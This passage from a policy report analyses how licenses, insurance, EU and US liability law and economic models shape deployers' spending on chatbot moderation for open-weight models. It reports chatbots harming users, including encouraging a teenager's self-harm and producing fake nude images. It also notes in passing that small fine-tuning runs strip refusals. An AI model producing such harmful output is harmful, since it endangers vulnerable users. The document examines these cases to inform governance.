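Klyman nevertheless expects private companies to follow acceptable-use policies, because violating them carries legal risk and most users have no interest in forbidden content. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) also says that responsible AI licenses may keep commercial firms from forbidden uses, though it describes them as better at setting norms than at binding anyone. This deterrent effect seems plausible for a bank whose lawyers must approve every license, since even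 a weak legal claim can be expensive to defend.

However, neither source measured compliance. Klyman also found little evidence that companies offering other developers' models had used filters to enforce those developers' policies, even though suitable tools were available. A firm might avoid a forbidden line of business but neglect to install and maintain a moderation layer, which is harder.

For a small shop, the legal risk may be too low to matter. In the earlier example, guard B saved the retailer about $660 a year but cost $1,000 to install, for a net cost of about $340 in the first year. A license requirement would change the decision only if the expected penalty for ignoring it that year exceeded $340. If the developer had a 1% chance of discovering the breach and acting on it, the penalty would have to exceed $34,000. Losing the license would rarely cost a shoe shop that much, since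 it could switch to a model with a permissive license.

### Competition on license terms

The ease of switching also limits what developers can demand. Klyman points out that a company's lawyers may recommend a model without use restrictions, so a developer that wants many commercial users has a reason to drop those restrictions. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, likewise treats openness as a market strategy in the competition for technological leadership. Under this kind of competition, cost pressure on deployers would also lead developers to loosen their license terms.

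Google's licensing of Gemma has become more permissive. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier models, incorporated a list of prohibited uses. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0. *Gemma 4*, the company's announcement, presents the change as a response to feedback and promises developers an ecosystem "without restrictive barriers". A post on Google's open-source blog, also titled *Gemma 4* (2026), praises Apache's "well-understood terms".

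NVIDIA loosened its terms in stages. Under a version of the license in use in April 2025, users lost their rights if they bypassed any guardrail. By October, they could keep their rights if they replaced the guardrail with a similar one. The new agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April has no guardrail clause and doesn't mention the company's AI ethics terms. The October license is still online, so it may continue to apply to some models.

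These changes fit the competition argument, but neither company says it was losing users to rivals with looser terms. A familiar license may have mattered as much as a permissive one. A lawyer who has often approved Apache 2.0 can approve it again in minutes but needs hours to read an unfamiliar license, even one that allows everything the client wants to do. NVIDIA may also have changed its terms to help sell chips.

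Restrictive licenses remain in use. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that leading model releases still rely on custom licenses. Black Forest Labs kept its filter requirement for the larger models in its FLUX.2 family, which it ranks among the most capable open-weight image generators, but released two four-billion-parameter versions under Apache 2.0. The difference may reflect risk, since the company's lightest models had the fewest weaknesses in its safety tests. It may also reflect bargaining power, because a deployer has fewer substitutes for the best model than for a small one.

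If the strength of license requirements depends on developers' bargaining power, the requirements will be weakest for the ordinary chatbots that most retailers need, because many permissively licensed models can answer product questions. A developer that required a good filter for such a model would mainly drive retailers to developers that didn't. A legal duty on all deployers would be harder to avoid because it would still apply after a retailer switched models.

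## Liability and legal duties

When the law lets victims recover damages from the retailer for harm its chatbot caused, part of the harm to others becomes a cost to the retailer. This raises *L* in the earlier formula for a guard's daily cost, where *L* is the deployer's own average loss per harmful request that the guard misses.

### How large a claim has to be

Most missed requests hurt nobody, and most victims never sue. Liability therefore adds a small chance of a large bill:

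*L* = *p* × *K*

Here *p* is the chance that a miss leads to a paid claim, and *K* is what the claim costs the deployer, including legal fees. This leaves out the deployer's other losses for now. If, for example, one miss in 1,000 hurts someone, one victim in ten finds out which company ran the chatbot, and one in ten of those victims wins a payment, then *p* is one in 100,000.

Guard A misses 500 harmful requests a day, and guard B misses 2,000. For the marketplace, guard A became cheaper than guard B once each miss cost more than about 27 cents. If one in 100,000 misses leads to a paid claim, that threshold is equivalent to about $27,000 per claim. At that rate, the marketplace would pay about seven claims a year with guard B and about two with guard A. It would save money by running no guard if each claim cost less than about $1,200.

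The chance of a claim matters as much as its size. If only one victim in a hundred could identify the company, a claim would have to cost about $270,000 for guard A to pay for itself. A deployer can lower *p* without protecting anyone, for instance by keeping no record of what its chatbot wrote.

### Why the bill may not reach the deployer

The victim of a scam message will rarely learn which shop's chatbot wrote it, so *p* is close to zero for this kind of harm, and even very large awards would barely change *L*. Liability works better when the victim was using the chatbot, because that person knows which company to blame and may have saved the conversation.

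A firm also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a shop could pay at most $20,000 before going bankrupt. With *p* at one in 100,000, its expected loss is at most 20 cents per miss, even if the victim loses $1 million. If the shop rents the guard by the message, its threshold for choosing guard A is close to the marketplace's 27 cents, so no award would be large enough to change its choice. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

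Some deployers are in another country. A victim who wins at home may then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which can cost more than the claim is worth.

Insurance can lower *L* too. Suppose each claim costs the marketplace $100,000, so that *L* is $1 and guard A is the cheaper choice. If an insurer agrees to pay everything above the first $5,000, the marketplace's own loss falls to 5 cents per miss. Guard B then becomes cheaper, unless the insurer charges lower premiums to marketplaces with a good guard. An insurer that tests chatbots before setting its premiums could therefore push the marketplace toward guard A, much as a strict customer would.

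Some policies now exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced clauses that remove harm arising from generative AI from general business liability cover. The clauses are optional, so a shop has to read its own policy to know whether it covers such harm. With an exclusion, the marketplace would again face the whole $100,000 and so would again have a reason to buy guard A. The exclusion would do much less to change the small shop's choice, and the shop's victims would lose their best chance of payment.

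In 2025 the insurance start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a specialist policy that covers claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. This gives the insurers a reason to measure performance, and the policy might suit a company whose model stops refusing harmful requests after an update. It would not cover a filter that was weak from the start and never got worse.

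### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even when they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it online. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones.

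The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. On a page updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) listed three countries that had adopted their laws (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight that had published bills. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* described many others as making no progress. In a country that misses the deadline, victims will generally have to rely on the older national rules for a while.

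Under the new rules, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised damage to their mental health, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and the loss of private data. They can't claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. A teenager whose health suffers after a chatbot encourages self-harm might therefore have a claim, but someone who loses their savings to a scam message would not, and neither would a customer whom the bot merely insulted. Scams and insults were the shoe retailer's two most likely problems, so the rules may hardly change its *L*. Victims can still use other national laws, such as those on negligence or contracts.

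The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a merged model would normally be exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker claim to the exemption, because a product can be supplied commercially even when it is free. A developer could also lose the exemption by using a restrictive license, since the directive describes open-source licenses as ones that let anyone run, copy, change and share the software. Courts have not yet applied these rules to model weights.

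Where the exception does protect a developer, a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to each firm in the retailer's chain.

| Firm | When it is liable | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It supplied a defective model commercially | The open-source exception, or proof that the defect probably arose after release and outside its control |
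| Software company that fine-tunes the model | Its version is defective, or it substantially modified the original | Proof that the defect lies in a part it did not change |
| Host | The model it serves is a defective component of the retailer's product | Proof that the retailer's design or instructions caused the defect |
| Retailer | It offers a defective chatbot under its own name | Few, apart from showing that the chatbot was not defective or that nobody could have discovered the defect |

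The software company's position depends on what counts as a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new one. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. But developers publish weights expecting people to fine-tune them, so the software company could argue that the change was foreseeable. A victim could similarly argue against the developer that the refusals were defective from the start if they disappear after harmless fine-tuning.

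If several firms are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This partly solves the problem of the shop that can't pay, because a wealthy host or developer may be in the same supply chain. The firm that pays can then try to recover money from the others, but a small software company can ask the retailer to waive that right in advance. A retailer that agrees has more reason to run its own tests on the model. According to Covington, the German and Slovak bills leave out this waiver rule, though Germany considers its existing contract law sufficient.

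### Whether a safeguard protects the deployer in court

Running a moderation layer helps a company defend itself under the European Union's product liability directive, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. But the layer is not a defence by itself. A court must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and an on-screen warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A retailer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party jailbroke its chatbot if a defect in the chatbot also contributed to the harm.

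A victim could not prove a defect simply by showing that a deployer used one guard when a better one was available. The legal standard is therefore a minimum, and a deployer under cost pressure would look for the cheapest guard that meets it. Nobody can say what recall or false positive rate this minimum requires until courts have decided some cases. That uncertainty might lead a cautious firm to buy more protection than the law requires and a less cautious one to buy less.

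The company that makes the guard may also be liable. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, a court takes into account its failure to do so. This could apply to a guard that lets through a message encouraging self-harm.

The new rules also make claims easier to prove. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the deployer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the deployer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This should raise *p* for people who know which company to sue. It also makes the earlier 27-cent refusal test more useful, because a retailer that had run it could show the court the results. A retailer whose model failed would have to disclose that too, which could tempt some firms not to run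 the test.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter more for AI than for most products. Countries are allowed to remove it, and Covington reports that Finland's bill does so while nine other countries keep it. The defence would be hard to use where fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, because researchers have published warnings about this since 2023.

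### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone suffers harm, and regulators enforce them with fines. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that put a model or an AI system on the market under their own name. A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

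Almost no one who adapts a model for a shop will reach that level. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. The computing needed for full fine-tuning grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so a company could fine-tune this model on nearly 5 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. The 1,600 examples that were enough to weaken its refusals total only about 800,000 tokens, if each averages 500. Quantization and merging need little or no training. The threshold measures the computing used to change a model, which is a poor guide to whether the model's refusals still work.

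The company could still be the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished chatbot rather than the model inside it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and not to an ordinary shopping assistant. The EU has also postponed these duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026 for listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

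### A legal minimum for safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed those duties, also added two bans that have applied since December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the rules if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

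For these two harms, an adequate safeguard keeps a provider within the law. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. It must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around it that don't involve significant technical changes. A filter might therefore pass if removing it takes serious retraining, but fail if any user can switch it off in a menu. A keyword list would probably fall short if much better filters were in common use.

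The regulation takes open release into account when it requires a provider to fix safeguards that people have circumvented. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had argued for this kind of protection, proposing that providers and deployers should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by others if they take suitable precautions and their systems don't explicitly facilitate such images.

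Deployers have much lighter duties. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make the forbidden material. It may do lawful work with a system that lacks adequate safeguards, and accidental output does not break the ban. But a company that builds an image app on open weights and launches it under its own name will usually be the provider of that app, even if it trained nothing. The law now limits how far such a company can cut safeguards to save money, at least for these images.

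The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, and smaller firms face whichever is lower. For an app with a turnover of €200,000, the limit would be €14,000. That might be less than the cost of a good filter and the staff to maintain it, so the threat of removal from the market may matter more.

### American laws and proposals

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims mostly rely on state rules about negligence and defective products. California has added two laws that affect deployers, and members of Congress have proposed federal rules.

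| Law or proposal | Who answers | Whether a safeguard helps |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, which could include a host | As evidence, for example that the defendant took reasonable care |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | The operator that offers a companion chatbot to people in the state | Meeting the law's safeguard duties prevents a claim under this law but not under others |
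| AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Mainly the developer; also a deployer that substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it | As evidence that the design was reasonable |

Under AB 316, a defendant can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that another firm was partly at fault. The shoe retailer could therefore blame the software company that weakened the model's refusals. The software company might reply that the retailer should have tested the model or run a guard.

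SB 243 comes closer to requiring a moderation layer. Operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This sets a lower limit on *K*, and the victim can point to the missing safeguard as the violation. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would not affect the shoe retailer. A company that built a companion app on open weights would have to comply whichever model it chose.

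The AI LEAD Act would put most of the responsibility on developers. A victim might argue that a safer design, perhaps one with a guard model, was available at the time. A deployer that fine-tuned a model heavily could be liable as if it were the developer, which would make "substantial modification" as important in American cases as in European ones.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would suit a case in which an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, but it might not cover a scam message that a user asked the model to write.

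### What courts have decided

No published judgment appears to settle whether a deployer of an open-weight model must pay for harm that a better moderation layer would have prevented. The closest cases concern other kinds of chatbot or deliberate abuse.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer received about C$812, or roughly US$600. If each claim paid that amount, guard A would become cheaper for the marketplace once about one in every 2,200 misses led to a paid claim. A filter for harmful content would not have caught the chatbot's error, because a wrong answer about refunds contains nothing harmful.

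*Garcia v. Character Technologies* followed the suicide of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims about the app's design proceed under product liability law. The company ran its own closed models, but the judge's reasoning concerned the app and could apply equally to one built on open weights. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the app's safeguards were adequate.

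Open models featured more directly in a 2024 lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney against the operators of websites that produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. The complaint traced such tools to image models that developers had released openly and others had retrained on pornography. The city did not sue the original developers. The operators were selling the harmful output itself, so the case is little help in judging the liability of firms that simply buy a cheap filter.

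### Where a duty should fall

A legislature could put a duty on the developer, the deployer or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak duty on the deployer alone can make the product less safe.

The developer moves first and brings the technology to a safety level β0. The deployer then raises it to β1. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. Their payoffs are

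`U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0²`

`U_D = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²`

where *U_G* is the developer's payoff and *U_D* the deployer's, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c0* and *c1* set the cost of improving safety. The cost is squared, so each extra unit is more expensive than the one before. Either firm can also walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Suppose *r* is 2, each firm receives half the revenue, and *c0* and *c1* are both 0.5. Each firm then earns 1 from each additional unit of safety. The developer's marginal cost equals its safety level, β0, so it stops at 1. The deployer's cost depends only on the safety it adds, so it adds 1 more, bringing the product's safety level to 2.

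Suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 1.8, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop investing in safety, because the deployer has to reach 1.8 anyway. The developer's revenue falls from 2 to 1.8, but it saves the 0.5 it was spending on safety. The deployer has to make the whole safety investment and barely breaks even.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, β0 | Final level, β1 | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
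|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 for the deployer | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 2.2 for the deployer | 0.10 | 2.2 | 2.19 | 0 |
| 1.1 for the developer | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.495 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 for the developer and 2.2 for the deployer | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.595 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the deployer makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect. A minimum of 2.2 raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety whenever costs have this form and both firms receive a share of the revenue.

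A legal minimum for both firms makes the product safer and leaves both better off, because each can rely on the other to meet it. A verbal promise would not achieve this. If the developer had already invested 1.1, the deployer would earn 1.6 by stopping at 2.1, slightly more than the 1.595 it would earn by continuing to 2.2. Expecting this, the developer would stay at 1, because investing 1.1 would earn it only 1.495.

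The example holds the revenue share fixed, although in the full model the firms negotiate it after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum could also backfire under several common ways of modelling that negotiation. The assumption that safety earns revenue is more doubtful, because customers often can't see how safe a product is. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so a weak minimum couldn't reduce their investment.

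### Why another model finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model of competing firms, each firm does whatever safety training the provider leaves undone, so a legal minimum for deployers never reduces the total amount of safety training. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety however much the developer provides, unless the legal minimum requires more. Every cut by the developer therefore makes the product less safe until it reaches that minimum.

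The timing of the fee also differs. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training the model, so it bears part of the cost of leaving more work to the firms, through a lower fee. A strict minimum for firms therefore leads the provider to invest at least as much as before. Laufer and colleagues' developer agrees on a share of the revenue first, then saves the full cost of any work it doesn't do.

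Which model fits better may depend on what deployers know. A marketplace that had tested its fine-tuned model would respond to weakened refusals by buying a stricter guard, much as firms do in Tsoy's model. A marketplace that hadn't tested would keep the same guard whatever the developer did, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption. No one appears to have measured which response is more common.

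Developers that give their weights away fit neither model well. If δ is zero in the example, the developer earns nothing from safety and invests nothing in it. The deployer brings the product to 2 by itself, so a minimum of 1.8 for the deployer has no effect. This result is calculated from the formulas and falls outside the theorem, but it suggests that backfiring is mainly a risk when developers earn money from deployers, such as through paid licenses or hosting.

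### Would developer liability deter open release?

The same calculation shows why many people object to putting the duty on developers. When δ is zero, meeting a minimum of 1.1 costs the developer 0.605 and brings in no revenue. The developer would do better not to publish the model unless it gains something else from publishing, such as a better reputation.

In Tsoy's analysis, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to a provider that charges by the token, safety and profits stay the same because the provider raises its fee to cover the bill. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise. If 1,000 marketplaces each paid seven $27,000 claims a year, and the developer had to cover a tenth of the total, it would owe about $19 million a year for a model that earned it nothing.

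The loss to society if developers stopped releasing weights is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models and had to infer it from related fields. They cite a European Commission study that estimated the value of open science to the EU economy at €65 billion to €95 billion a year, and a GitHub count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the 2023 count. These figures show that people value open work, but they don't measure how many releases a given liability rule would prevent.

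Exempting developers completely also has a drawback, because only the developer can filter the original training data. A deployer that has to pay for all the harm can buy a better guard or choose another model, but it can't cheaply remove knowledge the model already has.

A narrower duty would avoid much of the deterrent effect. The law could require developers to take specific steps before release, such as testing the model without its refusals, publishing the results and supplying a guard model, and leave deployers responsible for the finished product. Developers would know the cost in advance, and it would not grow with every download. This approach would also be close to the one Laufer and colleagues found most promising, a modest minimum for both developer and deployer.

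Enforcement would still be uneven, because many popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European victim may struggle to collect damages from them. The EU directive lets victims sue an importer when the manufacturer is outside the Union, but weights that a retailer downloads for itself may have no separate importer. If only developers within easy reach of local courts faced liability, some of them might stop releasing weights, and deployers could switch to models from developers outside that reach.
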